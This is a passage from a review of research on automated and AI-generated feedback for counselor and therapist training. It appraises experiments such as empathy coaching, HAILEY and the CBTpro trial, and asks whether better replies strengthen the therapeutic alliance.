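| Turning the conversation to oneself | not significant | −0.22 | not significant |

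On all six behaviors combined, people improved by 0.55 standard deviations with the videos, 0.98 with the coach and 1.26 with both. They improved significantly more with the coach than with the videos on four of the six behaviors, including all three that people should do more of. But the videos reduced unsolicited advice as much as the coach did. Perhaps people can stop doing something once they know a general rule, but need comments on their own words to learn what to do instead.

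In the study of 94 novices, empathy fell when they practiced without feedback. In this experiment, only 1.6% of the control group got reliably worse, meaning by more than measurement error would explain. This makes it more likely that the earlier fall had to do with that study's simulated clients, whom everyone met in the same order. It also means the coach's advantage in this experiment came from real improvement, not a decline in the control group.

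Individual gains varied a lot around the average. Only 21.6% of the people with the coach improved reliably, compared with 9.0% of those with videos and 2.9% of the control group. A four-minute conversation is a noisy measure, so others may have improved by less than the test could detect.

Participants did not simply repeat the coach's phrases. They used a whole recommended phrase in only 1.3% of the conversations after coaching, although in 26% they reused at least three words in a row, such as "it sounds like".

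The circularity objection applies here as well, because the coach and the scorer were both GPT-4o and used the same framework of six behaviors. The researchers therefore asked 150 people to compare pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone in trouble feel more heard. People chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points, but only 51% of the time, close to guessing, when they differed by one point.

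The coach's average effect was just under three points. According to the paper, a difference of that size would lead an observer to prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but the curve the researchers fitted to the raters' choices implies only about 58%. The gain is therefore visible to other people, but smaller than the figure of 0.98 standard deviations suggests. The raters also compared conversations from a general sample, rather than coached conversations with uncoached ones, and none of the raters was the person in trouble.

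Personal feedback may not be the reason the coach beat the expert's general instruction, because the coach also wrote rather than spoke, answered questions, and concentrated on the behaviors that the scorer measured. A fairer test would give some people written comments of the same length on a stranger's conversation. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the coaching as a whole works for ordinary people, at least a few minutes later. Counselors start with more skill and may gain less.

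### The activity that students liked most

Trainees who already know the basics may need a different kind of feedback. Louie and colleagues tested several kinds in a five-week classroom trial of the CARE training system with 25 doctoral students in clinical psychology. The students spoke with simulated clients and then reviewed the transcripts.

The researchers used a micro-randomized trial, in which the same person is randomized repeatedly. With only 25 students, an ordinary randomized trial would have had about six in each of four groups. Each time a student finished a practice session, the software picked one of four review activities with equal probability, so a student might get AI feedback on Monday and none on Thursday. The analysis estimates an activity's effect on the occasions when a student got it, averaged over whatever the student had been given before. This design makes good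 use of a small class, but it measures immediate effects and cannot show whether a whole course with feedback produces better therapists.

The four activities differed in whether students received AI feedback and whether they were asked to reflect on the whole session or on individual replies. Students who received feedback on individual replies saw their own words beside the model's alternative. They explained the important differences, considered how the client would have responded to the alternative, and wrote what they would say now.

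Students rated the value of the practice on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.61 for the baseline activity, in which they reflected on the whole session without feedback. It was 1.29 points higher when they compared individual replies with the AI's alternatives (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 2.29). Ratings did not differ significantly from the baseline when students received AI feedback and reflected on the whole session (+0.05), or when they reflected on individual replies without feedback (−0.55). The paper says that comparing replies with the AI's alternatives outperformed all the other activities, but it reports tests only against the baseline.

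This result is tentative for several reasons. Students gave ratings after only 91 of the 171 practice sessions. A software fault hid the reflection questions in 48% of the cases where students were meant to reflect on the whole session, although an advantage of 1.00 remained when those cases were included. Students also skipped most of the reflection, completing it after 16 of 88 sessions when it concerned individual replies and after one of 48 when it concerned the whole session.

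Those who did the comparison seem to have thought about it. They changed their reply in 15 of 17 cases with AI feedback, and in five of ten without it. In ten of those 15 cases, they combined their own words with the model's instead of copying.

But in the next practice session, the share of replies with strong questions was about 13 percentage points lower after the top-rated activity than after the baseline one (95% confidence interval 1 to 25 points). Louie and colleagues suggest that students were trying approaches the classifiers did not measure. Or the alternatives may have taught students to respond to feelings before asking anything. If so, fewer questions might be an improvement.

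This result could also be due to chance. The analysis, which the researchers call exploratory, compared three activities with the baseline on four skills. If those 12 tests were independent, at least one would be significant almost half the time even if no activity had any effect. The published results for empathy and reflections are also identical to the last digit, almost certainly because of a copying error, so it is unclear how at least one of those skills changed. The trial doesn't establish that the students' favorite activity made them worse at asking questions, but it also doesn't show that the activity improved their skills, and their ratings alone are not evidence that it did.

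### Software, peers and instructors

*AI-Augmented Psychotherapy Education*, by Louie, Converse and colleagues, describes how 29 first-year doctoral students experienced the system over 16 weeks and two courses. Their backgrounds varied, and some already had a good deal of supervised clinical experience.

In the first course, students took turns playing therapist and client for ten minutes a week. They could upload the recording for AI feedback, but only nine did. The others' reasons included worries about privacy, a preference for human feedback, and a suspicion that the researchers were building a chatbot therapist.

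Even these nine, presumably among the most willing, preferred their peers' feedback. They rated how constructive and helpful the feedback was from 0 to 4, giving their peers an average of 3 and the software 2. They also found peers better at helping them recognize what to improve (5.2 versus 4.3 out of 6). Both differences were statistically significant, though nine is a very small sample. Students said peers considered the whole session, including tone and silences. The software sometimes confused the therapist with the client and gave feedback on the wrong person's words.

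They also complained that the feedback kept recommending empathy and validation and overlooked other techniques. This became a bigger problem in the second course, which was about the alliance. Students practiced repairing a damaged relationship, responding to a client's romantic feelings and ending therapy well, but the feedback still covered the same eight basic skills. One student called it "repetitive and narrowly focused". The model evaluated one reply at a time, so it could not assess work that takes many replies, such as repairing an alliance.

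In the survey at the end of the second course, 17 of 25 students said the AI gave unhelpful feedback. The same number wished the simulated client could tell them how they had made it feel. It could answer, but the answer would only be another estimate by a language model. Partway through the course, a teaching assistant began writing comments on three to five students' transcripts each week for the whole class to read. Students welcomed these, and one thought the combination had "maximized our learning".

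Students also compared the system with Skillsetter, a platform on which they recorded a single response to an actor on video and received feedback from instructors. According to the paper, they rated Skillsetter significantly higher in several respects, but its table shows a significant difference on only one of five questions, the one about learning from mistakes. They rated the AI system slightly higher for equipping them to build an alliance, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The platforms differed in both the client and the feedback, so the ratings don't show which difference mattered.

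The classroom study and the micro-randomized trial almost certainly involved the same class. Both describe a two-course deployment with 25 students in the second course, and both report the same number of students choosing each of six concerns about the AI feedback. The papers are therefore not independent evidence, and the praise for some of the feedback in one and the complaints about it in the other reflect one group's mixed opinions.

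This class was also unusual because experienced supervisors regularly reviewed recordings of the students' sessions, so the students were comparing the software with good human feedback. A volunteer on a helpline with no supervisor might value the same software feedback more. The students preferred people's comments, but nobody measured whether they learned more from them.

### Help while the counselor is writing

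Feedback can also arrive before the client sees the reply. In the best-known early experiment, *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022), Sharma, Lin and colleagues built HAILEY, which reads a draft and suggests sentences to insert or replace. It might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" The writer can accept a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

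The researchers recruited 300 peer supporters from TalkLife, an online support platform. All of them received a short lesson on empathy and then replied to ten existing posts, and a randomly chosen group could ask HAILEY for help. Replies averaged 1.77 with help and 1.48 without it on an automatic empathy score from 0 to 6. The study is known for this 19.6% improvement, but the difference is 0.29 points and both averages are low. Other TalkLife users preferred the replies from the group with help 47% of the time, preferred the other group's 37% of the time, and otherwise rated them equal.

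Supporters who used HAILEY more wrote more empathic replies, but this does not show that using it more would have improved the others' replies. Those who had access but never used it averaged 1.13 for empathy, well below the group without access. They were most likely less skilled or less interested to begin with.

The people who wrote the original posts never saw these replies. HAILEY was available throughout, so when a supporter inserted one of its sentences, the score measured HAILEY's writing as well as the supporter's. The experiment shows that the two together can produce a better reply, but not that supporters became more empathic.

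Newer tools have been used in real services. *Real-time assistance in suicide prevention helplines using a deep learning-based recommender system* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at a Dutch suicide prevention helpline of a tool that searched earlier successful chats for similar moments and showed the counselor the five closest matches. The tool had no significant effect on self-efficacy, counselors' belief in their ability to do the work. Counselors did use it often in long conversations, which Salmi and colleagues take as a sign that counselors may want help with difficult ones.

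*Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling* (Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger deployment at a WhatsApp crisis hotline in India, where a "copilot" writes a complete draft whenever a counselor asks for one. The researchers analyzed 94,209 messages from 108 counselors over seven months, along with interviews and a survey. Of the 56 counselors who answered the survey, 55 found the copilot helpful, and nearly 80% said it reduced their stress. One counselor said it brought back the empathy they tended to forget when they hurried.

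Counselors substantially rewrote the draft in 29% of the messages. In over half of those cases they removed a question, and in about a third they removed an expression of empathy. They added empathy in only 7%. Training systems mostly encourage novices to ask and empathize more, but a tool that always recommends more of a skill will eventually recommend too much of it. These counselors often found that the copilot did too much of both. Some removed early questions so the client could lead the conversation, and others complained that the copilot moved on to solutions too soon.

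Professional counselors seem to want ideas more than summaries. In *CAIA in Practice*, Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues (2026) gave 34 of them a set of AI tools for four weeks of counseling by email, with students playing the clients. The counselors most often opened the suggestions for what to do next, followed by hypotheses about the client's relationships, even though they criticized the hypotheses more than they praised them. A diagram of the client's family and friends received 14 negative comments and one positive one, mainly because it got people's roles wrong. The study measured whether counselors accepted the tools, not whether the tools improved counseling.

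### What remains when the help stops

None of these studies of tools that help during the conversation tested counselors after taking the tool away. Once it was gone, counselors might keep using good phrases they had picked up, go back to their old habits, or do worse than if they had never had the tool, because they had practiced less.

About 70% of the Indian hotline's counselors who were surveyed believed that the copilot improved their skills, and the newest counselors were the most positive. But more than half of the 20 interviewed worried about losing skills. One feared being unprepared for phone calls, where there would be no draft to rely on. Pham and colleagues note that self-reports can differ from measured performance, and cite colonoscopy research that linked routine AI assistance to a decline in doctors' unassisted skill. Counselors who approve drafts may get even less practice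 than those doctors, who still perform the procedure themselves.

Feedback after a conversation has been tested more strictly. In the empathy-coaching experiment, the coach gave no feedback during the conversations used to measure its effect, and the 94 novices also had none in their last chat. Some of the benefit therefore lasted at least a few minutes, although the ClientBot results suggest that it can fade quickly.

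A service could test whether counselors learn from the drafts by giving a random half of its new counselors access to them for three months, then having everyone work some shifts without them. Raters who did not know who had used the tool would score those conversations. Higher scores among the counselors who had used it would mean they had learned something, while lower scores would justify the counselors' fears. A service that never intends to withdraw the tool might care less about the result, but its counselors would still need to work without it when the software failed or a client preferred to talk.

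### Features with evidence and features people like

The best-supported kind of feedback is specific comments on a person's own conversation, given soon after it ends, with examples of what they could have said. It has outperformed practice alone in two randomized experiments, one of them large. A short general lesson is easy to add, and in the larger experiment people who received both the lesson and the comments did better than those who received only one. But the participants were novices and members of the public writing to simulated people, and the software scored the results.

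Suggestions during a conversation reliably change the message the client receives, but it is unknown whether they have a lasting effect on the counselor. Having students compare their own reply with an alternative is promising because they liked it and engaged with it, but the only trial of it found no gain in skill. Students clearly prefer comments from peers and instructors to those from software, and there are good reasons to think a person who was in the conversation notices more, but no experiment covered here compared how much people learned from each.

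The case for scores alone is the weakest. None of these experiments separated the effect of a score from that of the explanation or prompt that came with it, and a low score gives the counselor little idea of what to do differently. Developers could find out which parts help quite easily by randomly hiding the explanation, the goal or the rewording from some users and comparing their next conversations. Until they do, a cautious trainer would choose a system that explains its comments and would not pay extra for more detailed scores.

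## Do better replies produce a stronger alliance?

Most feedback tools encourage counselors to ask more open questions, reflect more and show more empathy. Their developers assume that an accurate reflection makes clients feel understood and say more, and that the alliance grows as the counselor learns what the client wants and the client comes to trust the counselor.

Some experimental evidence suggests that better replies strengthen the alliance. *Recognition and Resistance in Early Psychotherapeutic Encounters* cites an analogue experiment (one that imitates therapy instead of studying people in treatment) in which therapists' warmth and competence strengthened the alliance. The .39 correlation mentioned earlier between rapport building and the later alliance is consistent with this. But most tools score something closer to the number of reflections in a transcript, which is much narrower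 than warmth or rapport building.

### Therapists who reflect more have slightly better results

*Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome* (Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 2,974 sessions between 610 clients and 48 therapists at an American university counseling center. Software transcribed the sessions and labeled nearly 846,000 therapist statements, of which 3.9% were open questions and 14.7% were reflections. It also gave each session an empathy score from 1 to 5. Clients' average distress, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell from 1.88 to 1.26 over the course of therapy.

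The researchers tested whether therapists who generally used a skill more had clients who improved more (the between-therapist comparison). They also tested whether clients who received more of the skill improved more than the same therapist's other clients (the within-therapist comparison). The table shows how many standard deviations clients' final distress differed for each standard deviation increase in the skill, after adjustment for their starting distress. Negative values mean less distress, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

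| Skill | Between therapists | Within a therapist's caseload |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | −.08 (−.16 to −.004) | .03 (−.05 to .11) |
| Reflections | −.09 (−.17 to −.01) | −.03 (−.11 to .05) |
| Empathy | .03 (−.04 to .10) | −.03 (−.10 to .03) |

Therapists who asked more open questions or used more reflections had clients who did slightly better. A one standard deviation increase in reflections was associated with about 0.07 points more improvement on the distress scale, roughly a tenth of the average improvement. The true association may be larger, because the software labeled reflections with an F1 of only 61%, and random errors usually make associations look weaker. But the interval for open questions barely excludes zero, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis.

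Empathy made no difference in either comparison. Its scores varied little between sessions, which would make a real association hard to detect.

Four of the eight authors own shares in Lyssn, a company that sells software for evaluating therapy sessions. Lyssn's summary of the study mentions the differences between therapists but not the null results for empathy or within caseloads.

The within-caseload result matters for feedback. If reflections themselves helped, clients who heard many of them should do better than clients of the same therapist who heard few, but the study found no sign of this. Perhaps therapists who reflect a lot are also good at other things that help their clients. Or perhaps therapists reflect more with the clients who need it, which would hide the benefit.

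Baldwin and colleagues found the same pattern for the alliance. Therapists who formed stronger alliances on average had better outcomes, but differences in alliance among one therapist's clients did not predict outcomes. This result and Zhang and colleagues' findings on reflections do not establish that therapists who reflect more help their clients by forming better alliances. Neither study measured both reflections and the alliance, so neither shows that the same therapists excel at both.

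Other research on reflections is less encouraging. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) pooled 43 samples and found virtually no relation between reflections and how well therapy worked. Zhang and colleagues point out that most earlier studies concerned substance use or unprotected sex, while their clients mainly had anxiety, depression or academic worries. That could explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

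### What clients say after an empathic reply

*Empirical Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) examined what clients said right after a therapist's reply, which is a more immediate outcome than symptoms. The study used 1,610 professionally transcribed sessions with 37 clients, containing about 243,000 turns of speech. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the therapist's empathy and exploration (questions and prompts that invite the client to say more). It also rated how much the client disclosed, which emotions the client expressed, and the rapport between client and therapist.

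The model's ratings had an average correlation of .66 with those of trained student annotators. The correlation was .81 for whether the therapist showed an understanding of the client's feelings, .68 for rapport and .54 for the client's anxiety. For several measures, the researchers chose examples that covered low, medium and high scores. This makes the test thorough, but it usually produces higher correlations than a random sample would.

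They then used structural equation modeling, which estimates several relationships at once. The model predicted each client turn from the therapist's turn just before it, the rapport in the previous session and the number of sessions so far. The main results were:

- Clients disclosed more after empathic replies and after exploration (coefficients of .09 for each).
- They also expressed more sadness, fear and other inward distress (.12 after empathy and .10 after exploration).
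- Rapport in the previous session did not predict disclosure (.00). It went with slightly less inward distress (−.02), a result on the border of statistical significance.

The first result fits the idea that good replies help clients open up, though a coefficient of .09 corresponds to only about 1% of the variation in disclosure. The association may also partly reflect what the client was already talking about. A client describing a parent's death will probably get an empathic reply and then keep describing it, whatever the therapist says. The published model does not adjust for the client's previous turn, so it cannot separate the effect of the reply from the client's continuing on the same topic.

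The study used rapport to predict what clients said, but did not test whether empathic replies build rapport, which is the question that matters most here. Its rapport score consists of four items about the bond, rated from the transcript, so it does not cover goals, tasks or the client's own view. Chen and colleagues conclude that rapport changes how empathy and exploration work, but they report no test of this.

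*Outcomes in Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* found that in text-based counseling, therapists' techniques and the topics discussed together correlated at .46 with clients' own satisfaction, but only .13 with the change in their depression scores. These correlations correspond to about 21% of the variation in satisfaction and 2% of the variation in improvement. What happens in the conversation may matter more for how clients feel about counseling than for how fast they recover. But clients who are already satisfied may also be easier to counsel well.

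### Cooperative clients make counselors look skilled

Suppose a counselor asks two clients, "What was that week like for you?" One talks for five minutes about feeling useless at work, and the other says "Fine." The counselor can easily reflect something back to the first client but has almost nothing to reflect back to the second. A scorer will probably rate the first session as more skilled, and the first client will probably report a better alliance. Skill and alliance would then be correlated, but much of the correlation would come from differences between the clients.

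An early study of 35 clients with depression found this kind of link. Supervisors and therapists both rated the therapists as less competent when the supervisors rated the clients as more hostile, impatient or defensive. Maaß and colleagues, who cite that study, used data from Weck's trial to try to find out which comes first.

They estimated each client's usual level on each measure, then examined sessions that were better or worse than usual. If unusually skilled sessions regularly came before unusually good client behavior, but not the other way round, this would suggest that the therapist's skill influenced the client's behavior. In every fourth session, psychologists rated the therapist's competence and the client's behavior, including whether the client showed interest and spoke openly. Therapists rated their clients' behavior after every session, and both therapists and clients rated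 the alliance.

| Measures compared | In the same session | One session later | Four sessions later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and client behavior, both rated by psychologists | Rose and fell together (.29 to .49) | Not measured | Neither predicted the other |
| Client behavior and alliance, both rated by therapists | Rose and fell together (.28 to .70) | Each predicted the other | Neither predicted the other |
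| Client behavior rated by therapists, alliance rated by clients | Related in 11 of 20 sessions | No clear pattern | Neither predicted the other |

Competence and client behavior were clearly related within a session, but an unusually skilled session did not predict better client behavior four sessions later, and good client behavior did not predict later skill. When therapists rated the alliance, good client behavior predicted a better alliance at the next session (.11), and a good alliance predicted better behavior (.08). These were the only consistent predictions over time, and there was no clear pattern when clients rated the alliance. Maaß and colleagues suggest that therapists may read a sullen client as a sign of a poor alliance when the client sees no problem with it.

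Skill may still build the alliance despite these results. The researchers never compared competence with the alliance directly, and four weekly sessions is a long gap over which to look for the effect of one good session.

Weck's trial itself is better evidence, because randomly assigning therapists to feedback rules out reverse causation. From the fifth session on, therapists with feedback scored 0.55 to 0.88 standard deviations higher on competence than those without it, but their alliances were no stronger. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

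The alliance can also affect what counselors do. Kadur, Lüdemann and Andreas (2020), in *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, reviewed ten studies based on session transcripts and found no clear link between types of statement and the alliance. The three studies that used the WAI had only 2, 7 and 24 clients. In the largest of these, therapists were more supportive in sessions with a weak alliance, presumably because they noticed that something was wrong. That correlation could be misread as evidence that support damages the alliance.

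In *Therapist-patient correspondence in internet-based CBT for chronic pain*, therapists' empathetic statements correlated at .41 with participants' messages other than questions. Here too, empathy may have encouraged participants to write more about themselves, or their writing may have given therapists more to empathize with.

### The right amount depends on the client

Even if researchers could rule out reverse causation, counting how often counselors use a skill would still be misleading if clients need different amounts of it. Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko (1998), in *Responsiveness in Psychotherapy*, argue that good therapists are responsive, meaning they constantly adjust what they do to each client.

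Suppose every client receives exactly as many reflections as they need, which is many for some and few for others. The number of reflections will then have no correlation with how well clients do, unless clients who need more reflections also tend to do better or worse. This is true even if reflections are essential to therapy.

The correlation can even have the wrong sign. Kramer and Stiles (2015), in *The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy*, give the example of clients who struggle to gain insight into themselves. Their therapists may have to repeat and rephrase interpretations more often, and these clients may still do worse than others. Across all clients, more interpretations will then correlate with worse results, even if the interpretations helped.

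The same could easily happen with reflections and the alliance. Imagine a counselor with two clients:

- A withdrawn client needs about 20 reflections in a session to start talking, and then rates the alliance 3.5 out of 5. With only five, the rating would have been 3.0.
- A talkative client needs only five and gives a rating of 4.5. With 20, the client would have felt interrupted and given 4.0.

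The counselor gives each client the right number of reflections, but in the data the withdrawn client's 20 reflections go with a rating of 3.5 and the talkative client's five go with a rating of 4.5. A program that learned from this correlation would weaken the alliance by recommending fewer reflections with the withdrawn client. A program built on the assumption that more reflections are better would also weaken it, by recommending more with the talkative client.

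Responsiveness may explain why Zhang and colleagues found no benefit within caseloads, as they suggest themselves. However, the same explanation could be given for any technique that shows no benefit, including one that does nothing. Stiles and colleagues usefully limit it by saying that more of a skill is likely to be better when therapists provide too little of it, for instance because they lack the time or ability.

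This is good news for feedback to beginners, many of whom hardly reflect at all. There is fairly good reason for a program to tell a trainee who reflects twice in an hour to try more, but much less reason to tell an experienced counselor to go from 15 to 20. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the benefit of each skill tapered off or reversed at higher levels and found no clear sign that it did, but therapists in ordinary practice may rarely reflect so often that it becomes annoying. *Treatment adherence* reports that some studies have found a curved relation between following a treatment manual and results, and that this relation can depend on the alliance.

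An experiment that simply tells counselors to use more of a skill would not answer this question either, because people compensate. Stiles and colleagues describe an experiment in which interviewers used four different styles with mothers of children referred for help. The interviewers obtained very similar amounts of information and feeling with each style, because both they and the mothers adjusted.

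If Stiles and colleagues are right, the alliance is a better measure than a count of the counselor's actions, because clients who rate it are judging whether those actions suited them. But this also makes their ratings harder to turn into advice. *Interpersonal Competencies* notes that researchers have not studied how skillful therapists decide when and how to express empathy, so developers have little evidence for teaching a program to make those decisions.

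### A session full of good reflections

A delivery driver who has started having panic attacks at the wheel might want to be driving again before his sick pay runs out in six weeks. His counselor might think the panic comes from grief for his brother, who died last year.

When the client says he froze at a roundabout, the counselor replies, "It was terrifying to feel so out of control," then asks, "When else have you felt that way?" The client mentions the hospital, and they talk about his brother for the rest of the hour. The counselor's reflections are accurate, and the client cries and says it was good to talk. They never discuss whether he came to work on grief, or what he could do about driving that week.

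Suppose that 20 of the counselor's 50 replies (40%) are reflections and 10 (20%) are open questions. These shares are far above the university counseling center's averages of 14.7% and 3.9%. A program would probably also rate the counselor's empathy highly and offer little criticism.

That evening, the client fills in the WAI. He likes the counselor and feels cared about, so he gives a 4 to the four statements about the bond. But he gives a 2 to the four about goals and the four about tasks, because he still doesn't know how any of this will get him back in the van. His average is 2.7 out of 5. By the usual definition, the session went badly on two of the three parts of the alliance.

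A really good reflection would have picked up on the driving, but a program that judges replies one at a time will not detect the omission. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave their model only the client's two previous turns when it scored empathy. Each reflection in this session matches what the client has just said, and he is talking about his brother because the counselor asked. Chen and colleagues' rapport score would probably be high too, because it covers only the bond.

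The counselor could have helped by asking, "Is getting back on the road the main thing you want from these sessions?" Behavior coders would label this a closed question, since the client can answer yes or no. A program that encourages open questions might advise against asking it, even though the question would have done more than another reflection to help the client and counselor agree on goals.

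The counselor may be right about the grief. Stiles and colleagues point out that what a client needs can differ from what the client wants at that moment. Bordin's definition requires the counselor and client to agree on a goal, but that goal doesn't have to be the one the client brings. The counselor could explain why grief might be behind the panic and ask whether the client wants to start there.

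### Learning to please the score

Counselors who see a score every week will learn what raises it, especially if a supervisor or employer also sees it. Even a counselor who isn't trying to raise the score may begin to reflect every third thing the client says, believing that more reflection is good practice.

Counselors can most easily raise their reflection count with simple reflections, which only paraphrase the client ("You had a hard week"). Complex reflections add meaning or emphasis and require more thought. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, complex reflections were associated with better results, while simple ones showed no significant association. But the researchers counted both kinds together because the software had trouble telling them apart. A feedback tool that did the same would reward simple reflections as much as complex ones, even though simple ones may not help.

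Stiles and colleagues describe novices who "blurt out phrases suggested by supervisors or treatment manuals" without noticing the client's state. Automated feedback could make this worse because it suggests phrases more often than supervisors do. Elliott and colleagues recommend that therapists instead watch for openings the client offers, and adjust a reflection when the client confirms or rejects it. A counselor trying to reach a target for reflections has a reason to move on to the next one before the client has responded to the last.

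This danger is real but easy to exaggerate. In the empathy-coaching experiment described earlier, people seldom copied the coach's phrases in full, and counselors at the Indian hotline often deleted questions and expressions of empathy that they thought excessive. But neither group had to meet a target for the skills the software encouraged, so these examples show little about counselors who are evaluated on their scores.

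### Feedback on goals, tasks and ruptures

The best reply to these objections is that software could look for agreement on goals and tasks, and for ruptures (moments when the alliance breaks down or comes under strain), instead of counting microskills. The doctoral students who practiced repairing alliances complained that their feedback still covered only basic skills, but the developers chose what it covered.

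Software can already detect some of the relevant behavior. According to the American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes*, a large analysis of machine-coded sessions found that clients improved more when therapists set goals in the first session, regularly agreed an agenda and reviewed homework. In *Action recommendations review in community-based therapy and depression and anxiety outcomes*, Spinrad, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used software to detect whether therapists in 2,444 community clinic sessions gave clients something to do between sessions and later reviewed it. Measuring these behaviors comes closer to measuring agreement on goals and tasks than counting reflections does.

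But the evidence that they help has the same weakness. Clients who have done the homework give the therapist something to review, and they may be improving anyway. A therapist can also set a task that the client thinks is pointless, like the thought diary in the first section. The software would detect the task and the review even though the client didn't agree that the task was worth doing.

The delivery driver's counselor might find it useful to read, "The client mentioned getting back to driving four times. You did not discuss whether this is a goal for your sessions." The counselor can check this against the recording and raise it in the next session. A counselor could also respond to this kind of feedback mechanically, by starting each session by asking whether the client agrees with the goals. But that question at least gives the client a chance to say no, which an extra reflection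 may not.

To deal with ruptures, software has to follow a sequence of replies. Stiles and colleagues discuss a session with Rhoda, a young woman with anorexia whose mother had gone away and left her to run the house. The therapist suggested that the mother was overreacting to Rhoda's claims of independence, much as Rhoda had overreacted by not eating. Rhoda fell silent and then changed the subject. The therapist softened the interpretation and, in effect, agreed that Rhoda had been given too much responsibility.

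A count would record an interpretation and perhaps a supportive remark. To give useful feedback, a program would have to recognize that Rhoda's silence was probably a rejection and that the therapist then tried to repair the alliance. Current language models can follow a conversation well enough to make this worth trying, but a client who nods, thanks the counselor and privately gives up is harder to notice than one who falls silent, as Rhoda did.

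Developers should therefore check feedback on goals, tasks and ruptures against clients' own ratings of each part of the alliance. *Protocol for a randomized controlled trial* describes a planned trial of exercise before therapy sessions for depression that includes part of this check. Lyssn's software will score each session for collaboration and empathy, and clients will rate the alliance on the WAI. If the collaboration score follows clients' ratings more closely than the empathy score does, developers will have a good reason to spend less effort on counting reflections.

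## Trials in clinics with real clients

The most direct test of whether automated feedback strengthens the alliance is to give it to some counselors but not others and ask both groups' clients to rate the alliance. Four studies have given therapists automated feedback on their skills or sessions and followed real clients. Only one has a reported alliance result, which comes from the website of a company that helped develop the software.

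The tools that suggest replies at crisis hotlines also reached real clients, but the researchers did not measure the alliance.

### Practice for treating psychosis

CBT for psychosis helps people with problems such as paranoia or hearing voices. It is hard to find in the United States. According to Lyssn's *Can AI Expand Access to Psychosis Treatment?*, fewer than 1% of behavioral health practitioners there have training in treatments for psychosis. Lyssn, the company whose software scored the sessions in Zhang and colleagues' study, worked with the University of Washington on CBTpro, an online training tool for these treatments.

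A therapist using CBTpro hears a prompt from a simulated client and answers aloud. Software transcribes the answer, scores how well the therapist used a particular skill, and gives feedback. The simulated clients are more like a set of standard exercises than like the language models in the Stanford experiments. The software gives feedback only on these exercises, so any benefit to real clients depends on therapists applying what they learn in sessions that the software doesn't assess.

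*Development and validation of a cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis online training (2025)* compared the software's scores with those of trained raters. The researchers wrote 28 prompts, one for each combination of seven skills and four simulated clients. Twelve trainers, 78 clinicians and 119 non-clinicians gave 3,958 answers, and the raters scored about half of them. The software's scores had an average correlation of 0.74 with the raters' scores, and agreement among the raters was 0.77.

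The study also reports 96% "human agreement", which is the software's agreement with the raters (.74) divided by the raters' agreement with each other (.77), not the share of answers that the software scored correctly. The mix of participants probably raised the correlation, because it is easier to tell a trainer's answer from a layperson's than to tell two clinicians' answers apart. CBTpro's users are clinicians, so the correlation would probably be lower among them.

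In *Preliminary investigation of an artificial intelligence-based cognitive behavioral therapy training tool* (2025), 21 practitioners who treated people with psychosis could use the tool as much or as little as they liked for two weeks. They got no time off from their usual work and logged in 6.57 times on average. The researchers found several technical faults, including intermittent trouble receiving the feedback. Neither of these studies measured clients.

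The randomized trial ran from June 2022 to December 2024 at 13 sites in five states. Therapists in the control group took a distance learning course in CBT for psychosis, and the others took the same course plus CBTpro. Syfrah (2021), a website that republishes entries from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, lists 601 participants in a version updated in February 2026. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *CBTpro*, another copy of the entry, lists 379 patients. The larger number may include therapists, since, according to the entry, the researchers measured paranoia only in clients.

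The main outcome was clients' score on a paranoia questionnaire, which they filled in at the start and after three and six months. The other two were a questionnaire designed for CBT for psychosis and a measure of disability. The alliance is not among the outcomes in Syfrah's copy.

The researchers first registered different outcomes. trials.co's *CBTpro*, which preserves the entry as it stood in March 2023, lists the main outcome as the PANSS, a scale on which an assessor rates psychotic symptoms. Under that entry, the assessors were not supposed to know which group a client was in. By 2026 all three outcomes had changed, and the entry described the trial as open label, meaning that nobody was blinded.

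The trial had been running for almost nine months in March 2023, so the researchers changed the outcomes after enrolling their first participants. They may have had a good reason, such as the expense of trained assessors. A questionnaire that clients fill in themselves avoids that expense and leaves no assessor to blind, which would explain both changes. But researchers who choose new outcomes after seeing the data can pick the ones that improved. A paper on the trial should explain when they made the change and what they knew at the time.

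### One group improved and the other did not

The researchers posted results in the registry on February 27, 2026. Lyssn, which gives no figures, says that clients of therapists with CBTpro improved significantly in alliance, recovery and paranoia at three and six months, while clients of the other therapists did not improve significantly.

These two statements do not prove that CBTpro strengthened the alliance, because they do not compare the groups with each other. Suppose the alliance improved by 0.25 standard deviations among clients of the CBTpro therapists and by 0.15 among the other clients, with a standard error of 0.10 for each figure. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a change usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error.

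The first group's change is significant, at 2.5 times its standard error, while the second group's is not, at 1.5 times. These numbers would fit Lyssn's description. But the effect of CBTpro is the difference between the two changes, which is 0.10. Chance affects both changes, so the standard error of the difference is larger, at √(0.10² + 0.10²), or about 0.14. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.38, so the data would be compatible with a useful benefit, no benefit or slight harm.

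The groups could even have improved by the same amount. If more of the CBTpro therapists' clients filled in the questionnaires, that group's estimate would have a smaller standard error, so its improvement could be significant while the other group's was not. The Stanford experiment with 94 novices had the same problem in its results for reflections and questions.

Lyssn writes that therapists' skill and clients' recovery improved "compared to standard training approaches", which may refer to a direct comparison. For the alliance, it reports only the change within each group. To show whether the alliance improved more in one group than in the other, the researchers would need to publish the average change in each group and a confidence interval for the difference, adjusted for clients who share a therapist. They should also list everything they measured, because the alliance was not a registered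 outcome. If the trial included many unregistered questionnaires, scores on one of them could easily have improved by chance.

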